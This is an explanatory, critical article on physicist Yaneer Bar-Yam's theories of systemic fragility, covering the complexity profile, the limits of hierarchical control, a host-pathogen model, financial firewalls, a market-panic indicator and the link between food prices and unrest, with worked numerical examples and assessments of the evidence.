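# Yaneer Bar-Yam on systemic fragility and cascading crises in global civilization

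## The theory of an interdependent world, 1997 to 2008

Yaneer Bar-Yam (born 1959) is an American physicist who studies complex systems, whose collective behaviour is hard to infer from the behaviour of their parts. In 1997 he became founding president of the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), an independent research institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He argues that ever closer links make the world fragile, because a local failure in finance, food, health or politics can spread across the globe. To counter this, he proposes separating parts of the system, keeping local reserves and acting through many coordinated local groups.

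The argument uses three terms. Interdependence means that what happens to one part of a system affects what happens to others. A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one part makes linked parts fail, spreading through the system. Systemic risk is the risk that the whole system fails, rather than any single part. An electricity grid full of sound power stations can still have considerable systemic risk if one broken line is enough to overload the next.

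In *Human Civilization II*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems*, Bar-Yam proposed testing a system's interdependence by removing or altering one part and observing the effect on the rest. If losing a large part affects only a smaller part, he called the system a complex material. If losing a small part affects all the rest, he called it a complex organism. He applied the test to the continents as a thought experiment. For most of recorded history, he thought, the disappearance of the Americas would have had little effect elsewhere, and even in the early 1900s the effects would have been limited. By the 1990s he expected wider effects, citing the oil embargo of the 1970s, the worldwide response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the disruption of supplies after the Kobe earthquake.

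Bar-Yam called his conclusion that civilization is now a complex organism "unambiguous", but his evidence is weaker than that word suggests. He held that the proper measure of interdependence is the number of bits it takes to describe all the ways one part affects the others, but he relied on well-known events and did not attempt that measurement.

### The complexity profile

Bar-Yam uses the complexity profile to describe how links change a system's behaviour. The profile shows how much information is needed to describe that behaviour at each scale, where scale means, roughly, how many parts act together to produce it. *Complexity rising* (Bar-Yam, 2002), an encyclopedia article for general readers, uses a cup of still water to show why both information and scale matter. A description of every atom's motion in one cubic centimetre would fill more than ten billion times as many books as the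 Library of Congress holds, yet an observer sees nothing happen because the random motions cancel. In a thrown ball, the atoms share one motion, which takes very little information to describe and has an effect at a distance.

For example, if eight people each choose yes or no with even odds, each choice carries one bit of information. If all eight choose independently, a full description takes 8 bits at scale 1, and there is nothing to describe at larger scales because no two people act together. If all eight always choose alike, a single bit describes their behaviour at every scale from 1 to 8. If they form four pairs whose partners always match, the description takes 4 bits at scale 1 and the same 4 bits at scale 2. A mixed group, such as four people who act as one, a matched pair and two who choose independently, has a profile that declines more gradually.

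| Arrangement | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Each scale from 5 to 8 | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent people | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Four matched pairs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A group of four, a pair, two loners | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| All eight alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Every row sums to 8 because of a general rule that Bar-Yam gave in *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy*. In a system of n parts, D(k) is the information that exactly k parts share. The complexity profile, C(k), is the information that at least k parts share, so C(k) = D(k) + D(k+1) + … + D(n). Information that exactly k parts share is counted k times in the profile, once in each of C(1) through C(k). The whole profile therefore adds up to the sum of k × D(k), which is always n for yes-or-no parts with even odds. Organization can move complexity from one scale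 to another but cannot increase the total, so people who want to act together on a large scale have to give up some of their independence on a small one.

The total stays fixed only while the parts stay the same. Bar-Yam noted that population growth and fossil fuels broke that condition after the industrial revolution, so complexity could rise at all scales at once. The formula also gives strange results for groups that are not neatly matched. If two of three people choose freely and the third always makes the number of yeses even, the formula gives 2 bits at scale 1, 2 bits at scale 2 and minus 1 bit at scale 3. The sum is still 3, but a negative amount of information is hard to interpret as a count of behaviours. Bar-Yam accepted negative values and connected them with observations that mislead the observer. The profile is sound bookkeeping for simple groupings, but nobody has the probabilities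 that the formula requires for a real society, so there it serves as a guide to thinking.

### The limit on hierarchical control

Bar-Yam used the profile to argue that the coordinated behaviour of an idealized hierarchy can be no more complex than the person in control. In such a hierarchy, two workers can influence each other only through a manager they share. Whatever one division needs from another has to pass through someone above both, and that person's behaviour must reflect every effect the divisions have on each other. A hierarchy, as Bar-Yam put it, amplifies the scale of one individual's behaviour but does not increase its complexity.

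Suppose the eight people have a leader who can handle only 2 bits. She can split them into two groups of four and give each group its order, but she cannot direct four independent pairs, which takes 4 bits. Appointing a captain for each pair solves this problem if the pairs don't need to coordinate with one another. If each pair's choice depends on what the other three are doing, the leader has to manage those dependencies herself.

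Bar-Yam saw history as a long series of such repairs. In ancient armies and on slave-built monuments, one person could direct many others because they all did much the same simple thing. As tasks diversified, organizations added layers of managers, each in charge of fewer people, who condensed information on its way up and added detail to orders on their way down. He argued that layers stop helping when even the condensed information is too much for one person, and that people then have to coordinate directly with one another in a network. His favourite example was the food supply of a large city, where thousands of shops, restaurants and suppliers adjust to each other daily and no one directs the whole system. Communist planners could manage a city's food supply only by limiting it to a few products in a few stores.

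Bar-Yam used the Law of Requisite Variety to explain why organizations need to be complex. This theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication, relates the number of different responses a controller has to the number of different situations it must handle. For example, a clinic with three treatments cannot deal properly with ten diseases that each need their own. *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) added scale to the requirement, since some tasks also need many people to act together. Organizations that cannot match the demands on them tend to fail. Because those demands come largely from other organizations, competition keeps increasing complexity. Bar-Yam claims that in the late twentieth century the demands exceeded what one person can handle.

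The argument is hard to fault for the idealized case, mainly because its conclusion is so close to the premise that everything passes through one person. But Bar-Yam himself said that real organizations contain lateral links that bypass the hierarchy and counter his conclusion. They also delegate. A president who leaves monetary policy to a central bank and policing to cities does not have to keep track of either, so the limit applies only to matters on which the divisions must act together through the top. The theory also risks being circular, because no case could count against it if an observer decided that every hierarchy that copes is really a network.

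The 1997 chapter lists eleven trends away from central control, including the fall of Latin American dictatorships, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, privatization, shrinking employment at the largest American companies and a loss of dominance within families. These trends illustrate Bar-Yam's argument, but he did not measure the complexity of any government or of the demands on it, and his list cannot rule out debt, war and the end of the Cold War as rival explanations. He presented his argument as "a reasonable case, where counter arguments are possible and to be respected". He estimated the complexity of a human being at about 100 million bits, or thirty books, but gave no figure for civilization because, he argued, an individual less complex than civilization could not work one out. This is consistent with his theory, but it means that the central comparison cannot be tested directly.

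Bar-Yam also did not predict that hierarchies would vanish. Different parts of a complex system may work in different ways. Nerves control muscles, for example, while the brain is a network. He therefore wrote that Japan's relatively centralized economy might fail, or might prosper by sticking to products that suit central control. Because the theory allows both outcomes, it is little help in predicting what will happen to Japan. A narrower claim survives these objections and is still useful, which is that where many groups must constantly adjust to one another, sending every adjustment through one office will eventually fail.

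### The host-pathogen model

The complexity profile measures how far parts of a system act together, but not whether a shock will fade or spread, so it does not show that links are dangerous. Bar-Yam addressed the spread of shocks with a separate model from evolutionary biology. Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002), in *Relationship between measures of fitness and time scale in evolution*, simulated predators and prey, or equally pathogens and hosts, spread out over space. The mutants that initially reproduced fastest left lineages that eventually died out, because they used up the prey around them. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, then asked what happens when some individuals can travel far.

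Their world is a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so that every site has four neighbours. A site is empty, holds a healthy host or holds an infected one. At each time step:

- A healthy host reproduces into each neighbouring empty site with a fixed probability, the regrowth rate. Infected hosts do not reproduce.
- An infected host infects each neighbouring healthy host with a probability that depends on the strain it carries.
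- An infected host dies with a fixed probability and leaves its site empty. No host recovers.
- Now and then a strain mutates and becomes slightly more or slightly less infectious.

If everyone can infect everyone else, the more infectious strain always wins, infectiousness keeps rising, and in most settings the pathogen kills off its hosts and goes extinct. On the grid, by contrast, an aggressive strain spreads quickly through its patch, kills the hosts there and dies out locally because it is surrounded by empty sites. Milder strains survive elsewhere, and hosts grow back into the gap. Over many generations the milder strains win, although an aggressive one may be increasing at any given moment.

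Rauch and Bar-Yam then cut each link between neighbours with probability p and reconnected it to a random site anywhere on the grid. Long links let an aggressive strain reach a fresh patch before it has exhausted its own. They ran the simulations for 100,000 generations and recorded how often host and pathogen both lasted to the end. As p rose, both at first survived in every run, but then the share of runs in which they did dropped abruptly to zero. They defined the critical threshold as the value of p at which the chance of coexistence falls below one half. In a second version, which is closer to airborne spread, only the pathogen travels, and p is its chance of trying to jump to a random site.

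| Chance per step that an infected host dies | Fixed links, regrowth 0.05 | Fixed links, regrowth 0.2 | Random jumps, regrowth 0.05 | Random jumps, regrowth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | no threshold | 0.1 | no threshold |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.005 | no threshold |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Rauch and Bar-Yam's rewiring thresholds vary enormously. Rewiring one link in ten thousand is enough to end coexistence when regrowth is slow and the pathogen is very deadly, but no amount of rewiring ends it when regrowth is fast and the pathogen is less deadly. Much of the variation depends on the size of the patches of hosts that a pathogen occupies before long links are added. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to patch area to the power 1.5, so making patches four times as large lowers it to about an eighth. An aggressive strain lasts longer in a large patch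 and has more chances to jump along a long link.

According to the paper, a system can tolerate some long-range mixing, and in certain settings a lot of it. But its stability so far is not evidence that it can tolerate slightly more, because there is hardly any warning before it reaches the threshold. The paper therefore concluded that humanity might enter an era of large pandemics unless it limited global transport or the effects of transport.

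Bar-Yam later described the outcome more starkly than the paper had, and the difference matters a great deal to whether the model predicts human extinction. In *Transition to extinction* (2016), an essay for general readers, he wrote that past the critical point "the entire host population dies", and the pathogen with it. In the 2006 paper, the number of hosts collapses and the pathogen then reliably goes extinct, but the hosts only "sometimes" die out as well. The paper's curve shows the chance that *both* survive, so a fall to zero does not by itself mean that no host is left.

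Bar-Yam set out the model's limits most plainly in the 2016 essay. The model leaves out how people respond to an epidemic, so it describes what would happen if they failed to respond fast enough or well enough. On how near the real world is to the threshold, he wrote, "We don't know". The model cannot settle the question because, as the table shows, plausible-looking settings can put the threshold as low as one link in ten thousand or produce no threshold at all. The model also assumes that every infection ends in death, that no one becomes immune, and that hosts do not evolve, the last on the grounds that new pathogens change quickly. It shows that long-range links can suddenly remove the penalty that normally holds aggressive strains in check, but it gives no probability that this will happen to human beings.

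### From capacity to vulnerability

In his early writing, Bar-Yam saw interdependence mostly as good news. In the 1997 chapter, he suggested that the human collective would come to protect individuals better than they could protect themselves, and he treated the wars in Bosnia and Chechnya as leftovers of an outdated outlook. He ended the 2002 article by describing civilization's "remarkable capacity for responding to external and internal challenges". He added that complexity does not guarantee any organism's survival, but he cited the global effects of a lost factory or a distant earthquake mainly to show that the world had become one system.

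By April 2008 Bar-Yam saw the same facts as grounds for alarm. The journalist Debora MacKenzie quoted him in two linked cover stories for the magazine *New Scientist*. *Why the demise of civilisation may be inevitable* (MacKenzie, 2008) quotes him as saying, "Complexity leads to higher vulnerability in some ways." He compared a networked society to a multicellular animal, in which "random damage is like lopping a chunk off a sheep". Whether the sheep lives depends on which chunk is lost, and nobody knows beforehand which chunks of civilization are vital. NECSI said on its website that interconnection enhances human abilities and also creates collective risks.

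This changed the emphasis more than the theory. The 1997 definition of a complex organism, as something affected throughout by the loss of a small part, already implied the vulnerability. In between, the host-pathogen work had given Bar-Yam a concrete example of links causing harm.

The companion article applied the idea to a deadly pandemic. In *The end of civilization* (MacKenzie, 2008), Bar-Yam argues that a hierarchy can replace almost anyone, even a monarch, but that in a highly complex system "individuals matter". MacKenzie compares two historical plagues. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people and feudal society carried on, while a plague with a similar death rate around AD 170 helped to start Rome's decline. The comparison only partly fits Bar-Yam's argument, because Rome was also a hierarchy. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter told MacKenzie that Rome differed in having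 a huge urban population that relied on peasants for grain, taxes and soldiers. This suggests that dependence makes a society fragile, whatever its form of control. MacKenzie also reported that no public study had examined whether a high-mortality pandemic could cause social collapse, so the scenario rested on expert judgement and on episodes such as a British fuel blockade in 2000.

Other people she quoted disagreed about the effects of networks. The futurologist Ray Hammond expected no collapse, because he thought distributed decision-making made Western societies sturdier than the Soviet Union had been. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon replied with the example of two villages. A link between them helps when one has a crop failure and can get food from the other, but as they come to rely on each other more closely, trouble in either one hurts both. Both men could be right, because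 Hammond was talking about who makes decisions and Homer-Dixon about who depends on whose supplies. A society can spread its decisions widely while all its hospitals wait for the same delivery. Bar-Yam's case against hierarchy supports Hammond on the first point. His 2008 warnings concern the second, but he had no model of an economy to support them, only the general remark that "almost any part is critical if you lose enough of it".

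The concrete remedies in MacKenzie's article came from Homer-Dixon, who suggested producing more food and energy locally and keeping larger inventories. Bar-Yam said the key issue was whether societies respond successfully to their new vulnerabilities, and observed that subsistence farmers have the least to lose.

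## The financial crisis and the case for firewalls, 2008 to 2011

When Bar-Yam gave his warnings in 2008, a real cascade had already begun. American house prices were falling, and financial firms had invested heavily in securities backed by mortgages. The losses led to insolvencies in the United States and elsewhere, and then to a long recession. By March 2009, Bar-Yam and three colleagues had drafted a study of how trouble in one sector could spread to the others. They revised it in November 2010.

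### A network drawn from share prices

Harmon, Stacey and colleagues (2010), in *Networks of Economic Market Interdependence and Systemic Risk*, inferred links between companies from movements in their share prices. They took the 500 companies with the largest trading volume and calculated the correlation between each pair's daily returns for each year from 2003 to 2008. They counted the highest 6.25% of correlations as links. Their maps show finance, technology and basic materials, a sector that includes the oil companies. They left out sectors whose companies' share prices did not move together, because a map of the whole market obscured the pattern.

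In 2003 companies that financed real estate formed a cluster of their own. The gap between them and the rest of finance was statistically clear until the end of 2004, but undetectable from the second quarter of 2007. It closed at about the time house prices turned and Google searches for "housing bubble" peaked. Technology companies had moved closely together while the economy grew, but did so much less in 2008. Oil companies increasingly moved with other producers of basic materials as commodity prices jumped, possibly because investors were leaving housing for commodities.

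The maps always keep the top sixteenth of correlations, so they show which companies moved together most in a given year, but not whether the whole market was moving together more. To measure that, Harmon and colleagues averaged correlations over twelve-month windows going back to 1985. The averages were higher when the market fell (p < 0.02).

They inferred that finance links otherwise largely unrelated parts of the economy, especially in a downturn. For example, if a housebuilder defaults on a bank loan, the bank may lend less to a software company and a mine that have never dealt with the builder.

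The correlations fit this account but cannot establish it. Fear of a recession can push down hundreds of share prices on the same day, even if the companies owe each other nothing. The study has no data on loans or defaults between companies, so it cannot show failures passing from one to another. Harmon and colleagues described price correlations as a measure of *perceived* dependence, which includes herding among investors. Real estate may have merged with the rest of finance because financial firms were about to cause each other to fail through unpaid debts, or because investors realized that the firms all owned similar bad mortgages.

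### Firewalls on the model of Glass-Steagall

Regulators can reduce risk by limiting how much banks invest relative to their capital, but this also limits growth. Harmon and colleagues instead proposed firewalls, which would separate the financial services used by different economic sectors to stop failure from spreading between them. A bank that lent only to property companies could still fail, but its failure would be unlikely to damage the whole economy.

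Their precedent was the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929 to separate investment banking from the retail banks that hold household deposits. Other laws and customs separated banks from insurers and savings and loan associations, and kept banks within state borders. The Act's protections eroded over the years, and Congress repealed it in 1999. One argument for deregulation was that a bank with investments in many sectors would be more stable. Harmon and colleagues replied that such investments tie the sectors together and so increase risk. They concluded that the lost firewalls could have kept the housing decline from setting off a wider crisis. NECSI lists the deregulation of banking, commodity futures and the stock market among the major factors in the financial and food crises.

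The conclusion about Glass-Steagall goes further than the evidence. The maps begin four years after the repeal, so they cover no year in which the Act was in force. The Act also separated kinds of banking rather than sectors of the economy, and a retail bank could have been full of bad mortgages without violating it. The abstract suggests that firewalls would reduce systemic risk "without hampering economic growth", but the body of the paper says that separation is likely to have costs and that the trade-off between costs and benefits is "yet to be determined". The second statement is more accurate, since the study did not measure any costs.

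### When links share losses

The main argument against firewalls is that links also let lenders share losses. Suppose each lender has capital of 8, the most it can lose before it fails. Any loss beyond that falls on its depositors and other creditors.

| Loss | One lender bears it alone | Five lenders share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | It fails and its creditors lose 2 | Each loses 2 and none fails |
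| 30 | It fails and its creditors lose 22 | Each loses 6 and none fails |
| 50 | It fails and its creditors lose 42 | Each loses 10, all five fail and their creditors lose 10 in total |

Sharing protects the lenders until the loss exceeds 40, their combined capital. The same numbers apply to the dispute over deregulation. If five banks hold equal shares of the country's housing loans, a housing loss of 50 ruins all five, even if none has lent to another. If one bank holds them all, only that bank fails. In this example, the deregulators are right about losses between 8 and 40, and Harmon and colleagues are right about larger ones.

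Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a more general version. In their model, banks borrow from one another to invest, and each also owes money to outsiders, such as depositors, who must be repaid first. A bank whose investments do badly must sell them early at a loss. If it still falls short, it cannot fully repay the other banks, which may then default too. Every bank owes and is owed the same total, so any difference in fragility comes from the pattern of debts.

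The critical threshold for a loss is n × (a − v), where n is the number of banks and a − v is the cash that each normally has left after paying outsiders. For five banks with 8 left each, it is again 40. If debts between banks are large enough for contagion to occur at all, the results are:

- Below the threshold, the safest network is one in which every bank owes the same amount to every other. Only the bank that takes the loss defaults. The most fragile network is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one neighbour.
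- Above the threshold, the fully linked network is as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it defaults. A network does better if some of its banks have only very weak ties to the rest.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare these weakly tied groups to old-style unit banking, in which banks had few ties outside their own region. That resembles the separation by state that Harmon and colleagues had praised, so the theorem supports firewalls better than the share prices did.

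It also shows that the weakly tied banks survive because the failed bank's depositors and other outside creditors absorb more of the loss. In the table, a loss of 50 costs creditors 42 when one lender bears it alone, but only 10 when five share it. The number of failures still matters because each insolvency has costs of its own, as Jackson and Pernoud (2020) point out in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*. If every failure destroys another 5, the total cost is 55 with one failure and 75 with five.

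The best place for a firewall also depends on the size of the loss. If ten lenders share a loss of 50, each loses 5 and all survive, but a firewall that splits them into two groups of five would let one group fail. If the loss is 90, all ten fail without the firewall and five survive with it.

Other research makes it even harder to state a general rule. *Network Sensitivity of Systemic Risk* (2018) cites simulations in which contagion is most likely at a medium density of links, while losses keep rising as links are added. It also cites work showing that no one network structure is always the safest. Jackson and Pernoud report that banks with similar investments are more likely to lend to each other. A failing bank can therefore hurt its partner in three ways: both lose money on the same bad investments, the failing bank's hurried sales lower the value of what its partner owns, and the failing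 bank defaults on its debt. Both readings of the real-estate merger could thus be true. *Dynamic Spatial Treatment Effects and Network Fragility* (2025) summarizes earlier models in which, much as in the lender example, links share small losses and spread large ones.

NECSI researchers later modeled the trade-off in *How connected is too connected?* (Vié and Morales, 2019). In the model, a company with n partners makes 2n goods if nothing fails and none otherwise, so its average output is 2n(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure. If p is 10%, average output is 5.9 goods with five partners, about 7 with nine or ten, and only 0.5 with fifty, which is less than the 0.9 it would make alone. The model includes the production benefits of links, but partners never absorb each other's losses, so it cannot be used to answer the main objection to firewalls.

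Harmon and colleagues wrote in 2010 that "separation prevents failure propagation and connections increase risks of global crises". That is a reasonable rule for losses too large for the system to absorb, but a poor one for smaller losses. To apply it, a regulator would need to know how large losses are likely to be, how much capital banks have and who owes what to whom, and correlations between share prices don't provide any of this information.

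### Collective panic as a warning

Firewalls between banks would not stop a panic that spreads because investors copy one another. In *Predicting economic market crises using measures of collective panic*, Harmon, de Aguiar and colleagues (2011) looked for signs of such copying before crashes. They measured the fraction of shares that rose each day, ignoring the size of the rise. This fraction stays near one half if shares move independently, but if they follow each other, there are more days on which nearly all rise or nearly all fall.

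In their model, each of N shares repeatedly copies the direction of another share or of a fixed source of news. U of these sources always point up and D always point down. The probability that k shares rise on a given day is

f(k/N) = C(U + k − 1, k) × C(N + D − k − 1, N − k) / C(N + D + U − 1, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Good and bad news balanced in the data, so U equalled D and a single number described each year. With four shares, all four move the same way on 12.5% of days if they are independent, on 29% if U is 2 and on 40% if U is 1. At U = 1, the critical value, every possible number of rising shares is equally likely. For the real market, U fell from 5.79 in 2000 to 2.21 in 2002, stood at 2.32 in 2006 and reached 1.24 in 2008.

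The warning sign of a crash within the next year was a one-year fall in U of more than two standard deviations, after a period of increase. *Anticipating Economic Market Crises Using Measures of Collective Panic* (Harmon, Lagi and colleagues, 2015) compared this signal with standard measures of risk from 1985 to 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average's eight largest one-day percentage falls in that period came in four clusters, in 1987, 1997, 2001 and 2008.

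| Measure | Clusters predicted | Clusters missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Volatility | 3 | 1 | 2 |

There are 14,950 ways to pick four years out of 26, so the probability that random guesses would match U's record is about 0.00007. In *Anticipating economic market crises using measures of collective panic*, NECSI's announcement of the results, Bar-Yam said the team had shown "mathematically that there is significant advance warning" of a crash. In the host-pathogen model, by contrast, there was hardly any warning before the threshold.

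That probability is meaningful only if the researchers fixed their rule before looking at the crashes. In *Prelude to Panic?*, a review for investors, LeCompte objects that they appear to have chosen the thresholds afterwards, and that there were only four independent events. The choice of threshold matters because the measure fell by 1.67 standard deviations in April 1995 and no crash followed, so a threshold of 1.6 would have given a false alarm. One of the four successes was the fall on 17 September 2001, the first trading day after the terrorist attacks. Harmon and colleagues acknowledged both problems and still found p < 0.002 after allowing for them. They also varied the measurement period and the sample of shares, but these checks used the same 26 years of data.

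The measure has the same difficulty with common causes as the 2010 network. In the model, news affects each share separately, so an interest-rate decision that moves every share at once counts as copying. Harmon and colleagues argued that the balance between rising and falling days ruled out bad news as the explanation, but a year of alternating good and bad news about the whole economy could produce the same balance.

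In June 2018, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2018) applied the measure to current market data in *The Stock Market Has Grown Unstable Since February 2018* and found that it had entered its "danger zone" in late May. They wrote that the earlier method would lead one to expect a crisis within a year, and they raised the possibility of a one-day fall of 5% to 8% in the Dow. They cautioned that they had only 81 trading days of data, about two months less than the shortest period in the earlier study.

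No such fall came within the year. Wieczner (2018) reported in *Black Wednesday?* that the Dow lost about 3.2% on 10 October 2018. On 24 February 2020 it fell 3.56%, its worst day in two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks tumble as coronavirus spreads, sparking worry of global economic slowdown* (2020). A fall of 7.8% followed on 9 March 2020, which Fortune (2020) called the largest in percentage terms since the 2008 crisis, but the warning had expired nine months earlier. One false alarm from a shortened version of the method does not refute it, but this failed forecast was made in advance, which makes it a better test than the four matches found afterwards.

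Recent studies of other warning signs have also been discouraging. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) found that growing variance and slower recovery from disturbances predicted herding among small investors little better than chance. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examined seven cryptocurrency crashes in which forced sales set off more forced sales. The crashes had no common warning sign, and a pattern that seemed to work on the original data failed on new data. Neither study tested U, but both suggest that crashes may begin too suddenly for the usual warning signs to appear.

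## Food prices, riots and the Arab Spring, 2010 onwards

The financial crisis began the longest cascade Bar-Yam has described. He and his colleagues argue that as houses and shares lost value, investors moved money into commodities and drove up the price of food. In their account, high food prices then set off riots in 2008 and the Arab Spring, the wave of protests and revolutions that began in Tunisia in December 2010. NECSI's *The causes of rising global food prices (and the Syrian crisis)* (2015) extends the cascade to the war in Syria and the refugees who reached Europe.

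NECSI traces the rise in food prices to two American policies. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 lifted limits on commodity speculation, and subsidies and quotas encouraged turning corn into ethanol fuel. On its website, NECSI calls the Arab Spring "the result of two policy decisions made in the United States". The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this causal chain than for others.

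| Link | NECSI's evidence |
|---|---|
| Deregulation let more speculators into food markets | Legal history, no model |
| Money left falling markets for commodities | Timing, and a model that includes share and bond prices |
| Speculation and ethanol raised food prices | A model fitted to monthly prices |
| High food prices set off riots and the Arab Spring | A statistical test of timing |
| The Arab Spring led to war in Syria | Assertion |
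| The war sent refugees to Europe | Assertion, though hardly anyone disputes it |

### The price model

The Food Price Index of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which tracks international prices of cereals, vegetable oils, dairy products, meat and sugar, rose steadily from 2004, with sharp peaks in 2007–08 and 2010–11. In *The Food Crises* (2011), Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues attributed the steady rise to ethanol production and the peaks to speculators who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

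Ethanol's share of the American corn crop grew from 6% to 40% in ten years. From 1999 to 2010, both ethanol production and the food index (leaving out the 2007–08 peak) grew roughly with the square of time, with a correlation of 0.98. Lagi and colleagues therefore used the ethanol curve as the equilibrium price, the price at which supply and demand would balance without speculators.

The version published four years later, Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2015), in *Accurate market price formation model with both supply-demand and trend-following*, puts the whole model in one equation. In words, the change in the food price over the next month is the sum of:

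- −0.098 × (current price − equilibrium price)
- 1.29 × (change in the food price over the past month)
- −0.095 × (change in share prices over the past month)
- −67.9 × (change in bond prices over the past month), which has little effect because the bond series barely moves

The first term pulls the price back towards equilibrium. The second represents trend followers, and the last two represent investors who move money out of food when other markets rise.

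Suppose the equilibrium price is 150, shares and bonds do not move, and a shock lifts the food price from 150 to 160. The next month, trend followers add 12.9 points and the pull toward equilibrium removes about 1, so the price rises to 172. It reaches 229 in the eighth month. By then the pull toward equilibrium is stronger than the effect of trend followers, and the price drops below 150 by the twelfth month. The full cycle takes 23.6 months, which Lagi and colleagues thought realistic because farmers and buyers plan about a year ahead.

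The model closely matched the index from January 2004 to March 2011, including both peaks and the valley between them. In *UPDATE February 2012 — The Food Crises*, Lagi, Bar-Yam and colleagues (2012) extended it to January 2012 with the same constants. Food prices turned downwards during those added months, and so did the model's curve. This was a real success, although the model uses actual share and bond prices as inputs, which nobody could have known in advance.

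The close fit is less impressive than it looks because Lagi and colleagues adjusted four constants and chose the date when speculation starts in the model, May 2007, to give the best fit. Their trend-following constant is above 1, so swings grow. In the example above, the next trough would be about 355 points below the equilibrium price of 150, which is impossible. The model relies on movements in shares and bonds to keep its swings within bounds, so it is risky to use for forecasting.

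The case for ethanol is stronger because of the amount of grain involved. The correlation is weaker evidence, since any two quantities that rise at a similar accelerating pace will correlate closely. Between 2004 and 2010, annual corn use for ethanol rose by 95 million tonnes, while the combined net grain exports of China and India, whose richer diets many people blamed, fell by only 5 million. Lagi and colleagues also ruled out the Australian drought, because Australia grows about 1.8% of the world's grain, and oil, because its price peaked after that of wheat. NECSI overstates the result when it holds ethanol "single-handedly responsible for doubling global food prices", since Lagi and colleagues' February 2012 update put the equilibrium price about 50% above its level before the ethanol boom.

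### The dispute over speculation

Lagi and colleagues singled out index funds, which let investors bet on a basket of commodities and almost always bet on a rise. The agricultural economists Irwin and Sanders doubt that these funds did much harm. Their review of the research, *Index Funds, Financialization, and Commodity Futures Markets* (2011), found weaknesses in the data and methods of studies that blamed the funds, and noted that other studies had found no systematic relationship between the funds' holdings and prices. Their later review, *Financialization and Structural Change in Commodity Futures Markets*, again found "little evidence" that the funds had caused a massive bubble. farmdoc daily (2011), a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, pointed out that the funds' holdings had built up and peaked before the price rise of 2007–08.

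Some economists went further and argued that investors in futures, which are contracts for later delivery, cannot affect the price of actual grain because they never receive any. Lagi and colleagues responded by asking people who set prices at granaries, who said they start from the Chicago futures price and adjust it for transport, profit and sometimes local supply. This is a good reply to that argument, but it does not show that speculators moved the futures price, which Irwin and Sanders question.

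NECSI's other evidence is also open to more than one reading. Lagi and colleagues cited statistical tests in which increases in investment preceded increases in prices, and they dismissed a contrary study for the OECD as statistically invalid. Frenk's *Review of Irwin and Sanders 2010 OECD Reports* (2010), written for the nonprofit Better Markets, disputed that study too. Lagi and colleagues also noted that world grain stocks grew fastest in the year after the first peak, as they would if speculation had priced buyers out of the market. But a price rise caused by a shortage would also lead farmers to plant more and buyers to use less, and stocks would then recover.

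The two sides are partly arguing about different investors. A fund that buys a basket of commodities and holds it is not following a trend, and the NECSI model contains no data on what anyone held. Evidence that index funds did not raise prices therefore does not refute the model, nor does the model's fit show that these funds, or the law that allowed them to grow, were to blame. Speculators may well have amplified the peaks, but the evidence that deregulation raised food prices is much weaker than the evidence that ethanol did.

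### The riot threshold

Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa*, compared the food index with the dates of food riots and political protests. More than 60 food riots occurred in 30 countries in 2008, when prices peaked. Prices fell and then rose higher still around the start of 2011, when riots broke out in Mauritania and Uganda and the Arab Spring spread. Lagi and colleagues concluded that food riots occur above a threshold of 210 on the index, and they put the probability that the pattern was due to chance below 10⁻⁷.

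Bar-Yam and his colleagues explained the threshold by what people expect of a government. Poor people may put up with a cruel regime as long as it keeps them fed. When they can no longer afford food, they have little left to lose, and any incident can set off protests, even if the world market rather than their government is at fault. The protesters then raise their other grievances too. This would explain why the crowds in Tunis and Cairo demanded political change, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because even protests that never mention food can be counted as evidence for it.

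The tiny probability assumes that the riots were independent, which is unlikely when they share a cause and people copy what they see on the news. For the Arab Spring, Lagi and colleagues ran a more cautious test that treated all the uprisings as one event. Prices were above their threshold in only about 15 of the 257 months from January 1990 to May 2011, so the chance that a single event would fall in such a month was just under 6%. If the 2008 riots count as a second independent event, the chance that both would fall in such months is about 0.4%. Even that figure is too low, because they chose the threshold after seeing when the riots happened.

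On 13 December 2010 NECSI sent the US government a report on the effects of the financial crisis. The report identified a risk of unrest and political instability from food prices. Four days later Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Tunisia, which set off the uprising there. Lagi and colleagues do not say that the report named a country or a date, and the general risk was already visible from the riots of 2008 and another in Mozambique in September 2010.

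### Forecasts and later prices

In the unrest study, Lagi and colleagues also extended the rising trend in food prices and calculated that it would cross the threshold in July 2012, or during 2013 after allowing for inflation. From then on, they expected persistent and growing unrest even without another speculative peak. In February 2012 they added that, unless policy changed, a new bubble would lift prices above the peaks of 2008 and 2011 by early 2013. After a severe drought in the American Midwest, Lagi, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2012), in *UPDATE July 2012 — The Food Crises*, brought the date forward and forecast that prices would reach the level of the earlier riots before the end of 2012 and then go much higher.

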